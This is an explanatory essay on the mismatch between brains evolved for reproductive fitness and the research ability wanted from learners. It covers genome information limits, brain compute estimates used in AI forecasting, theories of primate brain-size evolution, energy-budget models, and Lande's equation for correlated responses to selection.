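# Brains Evolved for Reproduction, Not Research: What the Mismatch Implies for Better Learning Algorithms

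## The argument and the terms it uses

Natural selection shaped the human brain according to its effect on reproductive fitness, meaning an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. Mathematics, science and engineering arrived late in human history, and skill at them can have had very little effect on who left descendants. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) therefore doubt that the brain shows how good at research a learning system could become. The easiest way to examine this doubt is to take a single skill, such as proving theorems, and ask how good brains should be at it if it never helped any ancestor leave more children.

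Jacobs (2023) argues in *How good are humans at mathematics?* that humans are not very good at it, because selection for mathematical ability was very weak. On this view, humans can do mathematics only because abilities that helped them survive, such as pattern recognition, happen to help with it too, and they would be much better at it if it had mattered for survival. This makes mathematical ability a by-product, a trait that evolved through its ties to another trait under selection. Others reply that selection favoured general learning, and that a good general learner loses little when it turns to theorems. Both views are compatible with the fact that our ancestors' brains evolved for reproduction rather than research.

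### The premises

The argument for large room above the brain runs as follows.

1. Natural selection acted on brains through their effect on fitness.
2. Fitness differs from research ability, which is skill at producing new, correct and useful results in mathematics, science or engineering, AI research included.
3. A system optimised for one target is rarely the best possible at another.
4. So a learner aimed at research could do better research than the brain does.

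Hardly anyone disputes that selection works through fitness, or that fitness and research are different things. The argument depends mainly on the claim that optimising for one target rarely yields the best result for another. A weak form of that claim is true by arithmetic. Let F(v) be the fitness of a possible brain design v, R(v) its research ability, and v* the design with the highest fitness. Then R(v*) cannot exceed the highest value of R over all designs, and it equals that value only if v* is also the best design for research. This holds whether the shortfall is one percent or a factor of a million, so anyone who thinks it is large needs a further reason.

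Biology suggests that some shortfall from optimal performance is normal. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (2013) writes the fitness of a design v as an increasing function of its performance on several tasks, F(v) = f(p₁(v), …, pₖ(v)), and notes that one design usually cannot be optimal at all of them. Lizards trade speed against endurance, and snails trade growth against a robust shell. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* (2015) explains that the fittest design lies close to the best design for one task when that task matters most, and near the middle when all tasks matter equally. Research was presumably never one of the tasks that contributed to fitness. If so, how well the brain does research depends on how much research has in common with the tasks that did contribute.

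*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) similarly uses statistics to explain why the person who ranks highest on one trait is seldom the highest on another that merely correlates with it. The tallest people, for example, are not the best basketball players, although height helps. Suppose intelligence and conscientiousness are independent and contribute equally to wealth. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly 500 are at three. A few of the 500 will also be exceptionally conscientious, and the richest of them will be richer than the ten. But a reader of the essay ran simulations and found that once the correlation passes about 0.95, the top scorer on one trait is also the top scorer on the other more than half the time.

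That exception matters a good deal here because applying the reasoning to learning algorithms requires knowing how closely usefulness for fitness correlates with usefulness for research across all possible algorithms. Nobody has measured this. If general learning helps with both, the correlation could be high enough to leave only a small gap.

In some machine learning cases, researchers could measure both quantities. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "objective mismatch" for training on one objective in the hope that a second, often uncorrelated, objective will also improve. It studied a machine that learns to predict what its surroundings will do next, then uses the predictions to choose actions. More accurate one-step predictions did not always go with better control. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*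 (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in simulated robots trained against models of human drivers and of people handing over objects. How closely the models resembled real human behaviour did not consistently predict how well the robots performed afterwards. Even when the researchers knew which behaviour a robot would face in the test, practice against a different kind sometimes gave a better result. These findings don't rule out some relationship between resemblance and performance, and neither paper's experiments are evidence about the size of any gap in brains.

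Objective mismatch, applied to brains, means the difference between the fitness that selection favoured and the research that people now want from a learner.

### Two levels of optimisation

Natural selection shaped the equipment each person learns with, but it did not train anyone to prove theorems or to hunt. Pope (2023) describes one generation of this cycle in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals are born and together perform many billions of steps of learning over their lives. When they die, what they learned is lost. Differences in reproductive success then slightly shift the balance of inherited traits, and the next generation starts learning again with that new mix of traits.

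Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which runs over generations and shapes the learning algorithm, the procedure by which a brain or machine turns experience into skill. The inner loop is learning, which uses that algorithm to produce skills within one lifetime.

The main evidence that the outer loop leaves most of the detail to the inner one is that the genome holds far too little information to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Naming the target of one connection among 100 billion candidates takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need around 3.7 × 10¹⁵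 bits. Even if every base pair did nothing except describe wiring, the genome would be too small by a factor of about 600,000, close to six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, counted the cortex alone and found a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, puts the genome at only 400 megabytes, which is too low, but a factor of two hardly matters when the gap is this large.

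Erdil concludes that the genome can hold the brain's architecture, its training procedure and some basic instincts, so evolution is more like a search over ways to design and train a neural network than like the training itself. This narrows the mismatch, because a graduate student's inner loop, learning within a lifetime, can be directed at mathematics for years. But the outer loop, evolution, never optimized the student's learning algorithm or inductive biases (the built-in expectations that make a learner pick up some patterns faster than others) for research.

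Those biases can encode more than the number of bits might suggest. Zador set out to show that much animal behaviour is innate. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a compact rule can specify a much larger network that already performs well. They trained a small artificial network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate the roughly 600,000 connection strengths of a larger network that reads handwritten digits. The larger network read 94 percent of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 percent for a network trained in the ordinary way.

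In their next test, which comes closer to the mismatch, they trained the network with the innate skill at digits to sort pictures of clothing. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random connections. Results were mixed with a deeper network and more varied pictures. When the task changed from photographs of objects to house numbers, compact rules for the first two layers gave a better start than copying those layers, but rules for the last two layers did worse than a random start. So an inheritance fitted to one task can help or hinder learning another, depending on which part of it carries over. These networks are tiny, and the researchers used ordinary training methods instead of selection, so the result illustrates a possibility and does not measure anything about people.

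*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* uses a model closer to the biological case, in which networks' starting connections evolve and fitness depends on how well the networks perform after a period of learning. One reviewer saw evidence that the networks had learned how to learn. Another wanted the networks to be selected on a whole set of tasks and then tested on one specific task. That experiment would be much more informative about brains that prove theorems.

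The amount of learning in one human life can also be roughly estimated in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Erdil assumes that each firing of a synapse does about as much work as one such operation, and that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses fires between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second (1e14 is a one followed by 14 zeros). A person lives for about a billion seconds by around age 30, so the total is 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. This includes everything the brain does in those years, even walking and sleeping.

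The number of operations per second is the uncertain part of the estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance. Carlsmith thought 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10 percent chance on a requirement above 1e21. Over a billion seconds, the range of 1e13 to 1e17 gives a lifetime total of 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Carlsmith also stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that these figures don't establish the minimum compute needed, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. The mismatch argument concerns this difference between what the brain uses and what the task requires.

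### Wrong target, weak search, physical constraint

A brain could fall short of the best possible researcher for reasons unrelated to its target. The clearest way to separate these reasons comes from the ethics of human enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask when people could hope to improve on a body they barely understand. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is that anyone who proposes an improvement should explain why humans have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer.

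One source of the mismatch is changed tradeoffs. Selection settled these tradeoffs for one environment, and people now live in another. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a minor one in a rich country today.

Another is value discordance, where the things people value differ from the things that raise fitness. Contraception is the obvious example.

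The remaining answer is evolutionary restrictions, of which Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish several kinds. Biology cannot build some things, such as silicon chips. Sometimes a species is stuck at a local optimum, where every small change does harm although a large one would help. Sometimes there has not been enough time for a useful trait to evolve. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it.

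Objective mismatch is value discordance in which the thing people value is research ability. Bostrom and Sandberg's worked example is mathematical ability. More of it might have lowered fitness in the ancestral environment, might lower it even now, and might still be worth having. They also discuss numeracy under changed tradeoffs, because hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten and modern work demands far more. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, likewise treat formal mathematics as a case of changed demand, and add that selection for it was slight compared with selection for general learning. If selection caught up with modern life, the tradeoffs would suit the present environment, but the objective mismatch would remain because brains would still be fitted to leaving descendants, not to research.

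The mismatch argument would hold even if evolution were a perfect optimiser. With unlimited time and access to every possible design and material, including silicon, evolution would produce the fittest possible brain, but that brain would not necessarily be the best possible researcher. Conversely, a million years of selection for theorem-proving would have removed the mismatch, but neurons would still be slow and evolution would still get stuck in local optima.

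It helps, then, to distinguish a wrong target (value discordance) from a weak search (local optima and too little time) and from physical constraint (what biology cannot build). People who argue that AI could far surpass the brain often draw on all three at once, as Jacobs does. Jacobs observes that technological civilisation appeared almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as brains could support it, so evolution had no time to go much further. This point concerns weak search. The observation that physics allows neurons a hundred times faster concerns physical constraint. Only the remark about low selection pressure for mathematics concerns the target. The speed of transistors is therefore not evidence of an objective mismatch, and counting it again under the mismatch would inflate the result.

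Bostrom and Sandberg warn that an argument from value discordance for a gain in mathematical ability should include a plausible account of how that gain would reduce fitness. If nobody can think of one, the proposer has probably misunderstood something. Bostrom and colleagues suggest one candidate, a brain with more capacity for abstract symbols and less cortex for smell, motor planning and navigating by landmarks. That exchange would seriously harm a hunter-gatherer but not a machine that only does mathematics.

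Their case for optimism applies less well to AI, because it relies on modifying something that already works. In their comparison, a mediocre technician who could never design a car may still manage to turn a BMW into a rain collector. AI developers have no working brain to modify and must build the learner themselves. Even a large mismatch would therefore show that a better learner for research is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon.

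### The brain as a reference point for AI

Forecasters use the brain as a reference point because it is the one system that everybody agrees learned to do research, and the amount of computation it used is roughly known. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, used his estimates in a forecasting method. As the research group Epoch AI describes it, the method treats the brain as a "proof of concept" and takes the computation of one human lifetime as one of six possible guides to how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. The same figure can be a benchmark for training efficiency, meaning how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Software that matches the brain has little left to gain if the brain is already close to the best possible learner for research. But if selection for other ends left the brain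 far from the best, software could pass its level and keep improving. Forecasters call this remaining room for improvement headroom.

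## What human brains were selected for

The human brain has tripled in size since Australopithecus and is now almost six times as large as expected for a placental mammal of human size, as González-Forero and Gardner (2018) note in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. It uses an even larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, put that share at about 52 percent of resting energy in infancy and 66 percent at its childhood peak. Large heads also make birth harder. Any explanation of why larger brains evolved therefore has to include a benefit that outweighed these disadvantages. The leading candidates are group living, finding food, cooperation and learning from others.

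### Four accounts of brain growth

The social brain hypothesis holds that the hardest problem a primate faces is dealing with other primates, whose rank, kinship and alliances it has to track. Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, measured the volume of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. Species with a relatively larger neocortex lived in larger groups, but relative neocortex size was not linked to the ecological variables in the study. Dunbar proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can follow at once. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) separately defines a Machiavellian version of the hypothesis, in which the selection pressure comes from manipulation, deception and alliances within the group.

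The main objection is that the correlation doesn't show whether large groups favoured bigger brains or bigger brains let animals live in larger groups. Other measures of social life have given contradictory results. One study found the largest brains in monogamous species, while another found them in species where several males and several females mate within one group, and both findings were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien (2017) recalls noticing this conflict as a doctoral student and deciding to redo the analysis with more species.

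*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared whole-brain size across 144 species. After correcting for body size and shared ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters and that no measure of sociality predicted brain size. Fruit is patchy, ripens at different times and often has to be extracted from a skin, so getting it may take more memory and flexibility than getting leaves. Fruit is also richer food, so it can support a brain that uses more energy. If fruit was hard to find, foraging was a cognitive problem that brains evolved to solve, but if fruit merely supplied the energy, bigger brains must have had some other benefit.

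Dunbar makes roughly this objection in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*, arguing that diet constrains brain size while sociality causes it to grow. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, add that the diet data in the 2017 study used inconsistent categories and disagreed with other published data. DeCasien is cautious about drawing conclusions about humans, in whom selection for technological innovation may have come first, with social life later using the same parts of the brain.

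Cooperation is also a social explanation, but the benefit comes from working together instead of outwitting rivals. Gavrilets (2015) studied it in *Collective action and the collaborative brain* with a mathematical model, where the measure is a simulated trait called collaborative ability, α. If each of n group members makes an effort x, the group's effective effort is n^α x. A group of eight is worth about 2.8 individuals working separately when α is 0.5, eight when α is 1, and nearly 23 when α is 1.5. Everyone shares the reward equally, which tempts each member to leave the work to others.

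In Gavrilets's model, collaborative ability (α) evolved under a much wider range of conditions when groups competed with each other than when they faced nature, as in hunting or defence against predators. Against nature, a group has to reach a certain absolute level of effort, and in most of the simulations individual effort did not evolve and α stayed near its starting value. Against another group, only relative effort counts, so when one group improves, the other has to improve to keep up. Gavrilets concludes that the ability probably arose through conflict between groups, which later used it against nature. As an account of the brain, the model is limited because it covers only the ability to collaborate and leaves out language, culture and other uses of intelligence.

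Cultural accounts start from how much people learn from each other. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes the cultural-niche hypothesis as the idea that accurate social learning lets a population build up local knowledge that no individual could invent alone. To test such ideas across species, researchers count published observations of social learning, innovation and tool use. These counts correlate with several measures of brain size, but researchers observe more of these behaviours in species they study more. Shultz and Dunbar found that their own behavioural scores rose with the number of papers about a species, and corrected for this.

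It is also hard to explain why culture took off in humans and almost nowhere else. Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled how brain size, energy needs and learning evolve together. According to the summary of their results in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026), social learning can lead to larger brains, but only a narrow set of conditions leads to a self-reinforcing, human-style reliance on culture and technology. In the model, animals that live alone can also evolve large brains. The 2026 paper tested this on cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, and found that ecological rather than social factors explain their brain size. So a species does not have to learn from others to evolve a large brain, although humans may have evolved theirs that way.

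### Comparisons across species

Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so a study that treats every species as an independent case will overstate its evidence. Researchers usually correct for this with a regression that accounts for the family tree. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, used this method to compare social, ecological and life-history explanations in 83 primates and 85 carnivores. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables. A score more than six points lower than another model's counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

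For whole primate brains, the best ecological model scored −190.8 and the best social model −184.2, where lower is better. A model combining group size, breadth of diet, length of pregnancy, lifespan and weaning age did much better than either, at −208.5, and group size still had a small positive effect in it. Social models did worse for the neocortex, the region that Dunbar's hypothesis singles out. The best one explained about 8 percent of the variation, compared with 48 percent for diet and home range. However, fruit-eaters had smaller neocortices than leaf-eaters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding fruit made the neocortex grow.

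Among carnivores, no social variable appeared in any of the best models. Besides body mass, the only significant predictor of whole-brain size was the number of offspring per year, which was lower in species with larger brains. Ecology predicted the size of the neocortex and cerebellum better than sociality did, but the two predicted whole-brain size about equally well.

Grabowski and colleagues think the standard regression is unsuited to the question because it assumes that a species adapts instantly when its way of life changes. Their method estimates how quickly brains adapt and gives less weight to recently adopted diets and mating systems. Across 128 primate species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 percent of the variation in brain size that body size did not. More complex mating systems were associated with larger brains, and leaf-eating with smaller ones.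 Group size had a slightly negative effect, due entirely to lemurs and their relatives. The diet result also suggests a different interpretation from DeCasien's, because brains seem to have shrunk in lineages that turned to leaves, perhaps because a large gut took up the energy, and there is less sign that they grew in lineages that turned to fruit.

Much of the dispute comes from differences in what researchers measure. In a meta-analysis of 44 published analyses, Shultz and Dunbar found that sociality correlates with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. They also found that innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and coalitions tend to occur in the same species, which they take as evidence of a flexible capacity for solving both social and ecological problems. If they are right, it matters less which kind of problem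 came first. However, Dunbar is defending his own hypothesis, and the behavioural records are uneven.

*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) is the comparative study that comes closest to examining research ability. It measured two regions that support abilities a mathematician needs: the frontal pole, which supports metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and planning. The study used 31 brains from 16 species and compared the volumes of both regions with body mass, daily distance travelled (a stand-in for the difficulty of foraging) and population density (a stand-in for the difficulty of social life).

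| Standardised effect on volume | Distance travelled | Population density |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Frontal pole | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.35 | 0.30 (not significant) |

Bouret and colleagues conclude that foraging shaped both regions and that social life mattered more for the frontal pole. That difference could easily be chance, because the density effects of 0.38 and 0.30 each have a standard error of about 0.15. Both regions also correlate at 0.99 with whole-brain volume, and distance and density no longer had significant effects once the researchers added that volume to the model. The study suggests that regions used for planning grew in species that travel far for food, but it can't separate this from the growth of the whole brain.

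McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, doubts that more regressions will explain how human brains evolved. He argues that nobody would try to understand racing cars by correlating engine size with the car's mass and shape, because engineers choose these features together under physical constraints. Brains and bodies also evolve together under constraints, mainly energy. On this view, the field needs a falsifiable model that predicts how large a brain should become under given conditions.

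### A model built on energy

González-Forero and Gardner provided one. Their model follows a population of females through life and works as follows.

1. The body has three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The resting metabolic rate, which rises with body size, sets the energy budget.
2. Energy goes into maintaining tissue and growing more of it. Whatever one tissue uses for growth is unavailable to the others, and genes control the division at each age.
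3. Brain tissue is costly. A kilogram takes about 313 megajoules a year to maintain, against 30 for ordinary body tissue. Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills that help to obtain food.
4. The female uses these skills in four types of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. How well she does determines how much energy she can extract.
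5. Extra skill always brings diminishing returns. Where they diminish strongly, a young learner soon gains little from learning more. Where they diminish weakly, learning keeps paying for longer.
6. Natural selection acts on the genes that divide the energy, and the model gives the resulting brain and body sizes in kilograms.

The researchers then ran the model with different mixes of the four challenges to find the one that best matched modern women. The best fit was 60 percent ecological challenges, 30 percent cooperative ones, 10 percent competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed 1.31. Human-sized brains and bodies appeared only when the returns to learning diminished weakly. Culture is one possible reason, because a skilled individual can keep learning from what others know.

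In González-Forero and Gardner's model, ecological challenges made brains larger and cooperation made them smaller, since an individual with a clever partner can manage with a smaller brain. Competition between individuals set off arms races that left bodies too small, or led females to give up on growth and breed early. These results are compatible with those of Gavrilets, who modeled when the ability to collaborate would evolve, while they modeled when more brain tissue would. Partners are involved in 40 percent of the challenges in the best fit, and González-Forero and Gardner point out that this could have shaped human thinking towards cooperation even if it did not enlarge the brain.

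The percentages are the values that make the model match adult brain mass and adult body mass, not a record of how our ancestors spent their time. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) say that they know of few data to check them against. They also compared later runs of the model with fossils. The predicted path to modern humans fits fairly well, but Neanderthal-sized brains appear much too early, and on the way to *Homo habilis* the predicted brain mass swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. According to the model, early human species got most of their food cooperatively and later ones mostly alone, which seems at odds with how variable cooperative feeding is among chimpanzees. McElreath adds that some predictions are sensitive to details, such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that the model leaves out cultural change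 even though culture may explain the model's most important condition.

### Brain growth as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 version of the model calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also calculated the path, which made it possible to see what selection acted on at each step. In the model, adult brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, but selection acted directly only on the number of ovarian follicles about to release an egg, not on brain size or skill. Brains grew because genes that increased brain size also tended to increase the number of these follicles later in life. Brain growth was therefore a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another that shares its genes.

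Much of this result follows from how the model defines fitness, so it does not by itself show that intelligence was irrelevant. The model assumes that the chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, so a cleverer female does not live longer. It also assumes that fertility is proportional to the number of mature follicles. Under these assumptions, only the number of follicles can be under direct selection. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge this, calling the observation "perhaps trivial in hindsight".

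Skill still matters indirectly in the model. A larger brain holds more skill, and skill brings in more energy, which can go into a larger body and later into follicles. González-Forero therefore distinguishes direct selection from total selection, which includes such indirect effects. Total selection on brain size was mostly positive while brains were small and became slightly negative once they reached modern size. Many biologists would say that brains grew in the early phase because they helped their owners get food and have children. In a similar model of cheetahs, where fitness depended directly only on fertility, fast legs would also count as a by-product.

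The definition of fitness does not guarantee that brain size and late fertility will be positively correlated, or that the correlation will be strong enough to produce a human brain. In the model, that requires hard ecological challenges, weakly diminishing returns to learning and, in the human scenario, ancestors that already had large bodies. If the ancestors had small bodies, brain size can collapse. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite genetic evidence of a link between brains and fertility, such as the large overlap between genes active in the brain and genes active in the testis. But overlap alone does not show that selection on fertility enlarged the brain.

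González-Forero claims only to have shown why the human brain could have evolved, not why it did, and notes that the model could be changed to include direct selection for cognitive ability. An earlier study concluded the opposite, that direct selection on brain size must have driven the expansion, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter. The two studies therefore disagree largely because they allowed selection to act on different traits.

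### Selection on traits closer to research

Brain size is only distantly related to skill at research, so evidence of selection on a more closely related trait would be more useful. Social skill is one candidate. Shultz and Dunbar cite studies of monkeys, apes, humans and other mammals in which individuals who manage their relationships well and are well connected survive longer or reproduce more. Hunting skill is perhaps a better candidate, since tracking an animal means drawing conclusions from sparse evidence. Anthropologists have reported that in several small-scale societies, better hunters and men of higher status tend to have more surviving children.

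These correlations are weak evidence of selection for reasoning in particular. A hunter's catch also depends on strength, eyesight and stamina, and status can come from wealth or from having many relatives. Good health may give a man both more meat and more children, and a man with more children has more reason to hunt. Even if hunting skill did increase fertility, we still wouldn't know how much of that skill was reasoning rather than physical ability.

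Genetic scores for schooling seem to offer a more direct test. Each score adds up many DNA variants, weighted by how strongly each variant is associated with years of education in a large modern sample. If people with high scores have more children, the average score should rise over the generations. In several modern populations, geneticists have found that people with higher scores have slightly fewer children. But ancient DNA from western Eurasia suggests that the average score rose over the past ten thousand years.

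The most serious problem with both findings is population structure. Groups with different ancestry often differ in schooling for historical reasons, so a variant that is more common in the better-schooled group will look as if it promotes education. The problem is worse for ancient DNA because large migrations repeatedly changed who lived in a region. A score can rise when one people replaces another, even without selection on the trait it is supposed to measure.

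Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, since they draw their variants at random from the same two parents. It also removes the effect of growing up with educated parents, who pass on a home environment as well as their variants. Within families, the link between score and schooling is much weaker, so a good part of the original association did not come from the child's own genes. The remaining association is still with schooling, which did not exist for most of human evolution. A variant that keeps teenagers in school today might do so by making them more curious or more obedient, and its effect on foragers is unknown. If the modern decline is real, it is a small example of objective mismatch, in which higher fitness goes with less of a trait related to research.

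### What size leaves out

All the brain-size studies are attempts to explain the amount of brain tissue. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare brain growth to adding parameters, the adjustable numbers, to an artificial neural network, which improves performance for a given architecture. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows that size alone can't explain how a brain learns, because two networks with the same number of parameters can learn very differently.

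The energy model illustrates this limitation. It measures skill in terabytes and fixes the energy needed for learning at 250 megajoules per terabyte throughout a run. In the model, genes can increase brain size, but they cannot change the learning algorithm, reduce the energy learning requires or make some subjects easier to learn than others. The equations are the same whatever the skills are, provided they bring in food. The comparative studies have the same limitation because they use the volume of a brain or brain region as a proxy for ability. A brain that grew because it helped with foraging might contain a general learner that transfers well to mathematics or a set of inductive biases suited to finding fruit, and either could fit in the same volume.

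## How selection for one trait changes another

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki concludes that the abilities to solve differential equations, ride a bicycle and play bridge must all be by-products of selection on other aspects of learning and intelligence. Animal breeders regularly see by-products, often unwelcome ones. Dairy cows bred for more milk, for example, have become less fertile. Geneticists have a standard way to calculate how fast a trait should change when it is not itself selected for, and it suggests that research ability could easily have risen as a by-product. Whether it rose anywhere near as far as it could have depends on what disadvantages more of it would have brought.

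### Lande's equation

The simplest case has only one trait. Lawler and Blomquist (2010), in *Multivariate Selection Theory in Primatology*, imagine a population with an average height of 5 feet 8 inches in which only people of 6 feet or more have children. These parents average 6 feet 2 inches, 6 inches above the population average. Geneticists call this difference the selection differential, S. How much of it reaches the children depends on the heritability, h², which is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that make children resemble their parents. The change in the average from one generation to the next, Δz̄, is

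Δz̄ = h²S

With a heritability of 0.5, the children will be 3 inches taller on average than the previous generation. In nature there is rarely a sharp cutoff between those who breed and those who don't, so S becomes the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average fitness.

Suppose that taller people tend to have wider hips, and that being taller makes people more likely to have children but hip width has no effect. Parents will still have wider hips than average, so S for hip width will be positive. To find which traits selection acts on, geneticists calculate a selection gradient, β, for each trait, which is the change in relative fitness that goes with one more unit of that trait when the other traits stay the same. Here β is positive for height and zero for hip width.

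In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande derived an equation that covers any number of traits at once, although others had found versions of it earlier:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is a list of the changes in each trait's average over one generation, and β is a list of the selection gradients. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each trait. Its diagonal holds the additive genetic variance of each trait. The other entries are additive genetic covariances, which measure how far the genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another. With two traits, the equation becomes

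Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Let trait 1 be skill at tracking prey and trait 2 be research ability. Nobody did research at the time, so trait 2 means how well a person would have done it with the right training. If it had no effect on fitness, β₂ is zero and the second line becomes Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁. Research ability then rises whenever selection favours tracking and the genetic covariance between the two traits is positive. Brain size increased in the same way in González-Forero's model, where direct selection acted only on the number of ovarian follicles.

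A genetic covariance can arise in two main ways. One is pleiotropy, in which the same gene affects several traits. A variant that helped a hunter hold more in mind while following tracks might also help a student follow a long proof. The other is linkage disequilibrium, in which people inherit variants of different genes together more often than chance would predict. Lawler and Blomquist consider pleiotropy the more common cause of lasting genetic correlations, because the reshuffling of genes in each generation tends to separate variants of different genes. Pleiotropy is therefore the more likely source of a by-product that built up over thousands of generations.

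### The correlated response

Breeders often want to know how much one particular trait will change when they select for another. The formula for this correlated response is

CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_y

where x is the trait that decides which animals breed and y is the trait that changes along with it.

- CR is the change in the average of y over one generation.
- i is the selection intensity, or how far the parents' average for x lies above the population average, measured in standard deviations of x.
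- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities of x and y.
- r_A is the additive genetic correlation between x and y, which lies between −1 and 1.
- σ_y is the standard deviation of y in the population.

The formula follows from the effect on x. Selection raises the average genetic value for x by i · h_x genetic standard deviations. A fraction r_A of this carries over to y, which rises by i · h_x · r_A of its own genetic standard deviations. Each of those equals h_y · σ_y in the units used to measure y, and multiplying the two expressions gives the formula. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* works in genetic standard deviations throughout, so it multiplies the direct response by the genetic correlation alone. *Genetic parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses a version of the formula to predict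 how breeding cattle for their methane emissions would change how they eat and grow.

Suppose i is 1, which is about what a breeder gets by letting the top 38 percent reproduce, and let h_x be 0.5, h_y be 0.7 and r_A be 0.3. Selecting for x then raises y by 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 standard deviations per generation. If the breeder selected for y itself, h_y would replace h_x and the correlation would be 1, so y would rise by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Lande's equation gives the same increase in y when the breeder selects for x. With heritabilities of 0.25 and 0.49, a genetic covariance of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105, and a selection gradient of 1 on x and 0 on y, the equation adds 0.25 to x and 0.105 to y.

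In this example, the by-product improves about a fifth as fast as it would under direct selection. With equal selection intensities, the ratio of the two speeds is r_A · h_x / h_y, which can exceed 1. If r_A and h_x were both 0.9, y would rise by 0.567 per generation, compared with 0.49 from selecting for y directly. Breeders sometimes use this effect when the trait they want is hard to measure. Success in research also depends heavily on luck and circumstances, so selecting only for published theorems might not be the fastest way to produce better mathematicians. But if r_A is negative, research ability falls as the rewarded trait improves.

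Nobody knows the value of r_A for tracking and research among our ancestors, and selection on any one skill was surely far weaker than in the example. But even with an intensity of 0.01 instead of 1, the by-product would gain about 0.001 standard deviations per generation, or roughly ten in 10,000 generations (250,000 years). The formula isn't reliable over so long a period, because selection uses up genetic variation and mutation adds more. Still, the total suggests that slowness alone would not have kept research ability low, so where the process stopped matters more than its speed.

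### Where selection stops

Learning ability takes energy, tissue and time. Selection increases it only while the fitness gained from a little more of it exceeds the fitness lost by using those extra resources. When the gain and loss are equal, the selection gradient is zero. Once the gradient is zero for every trait, Lande's equation predicts no further change in any of them, however strong their genetic correlations are.

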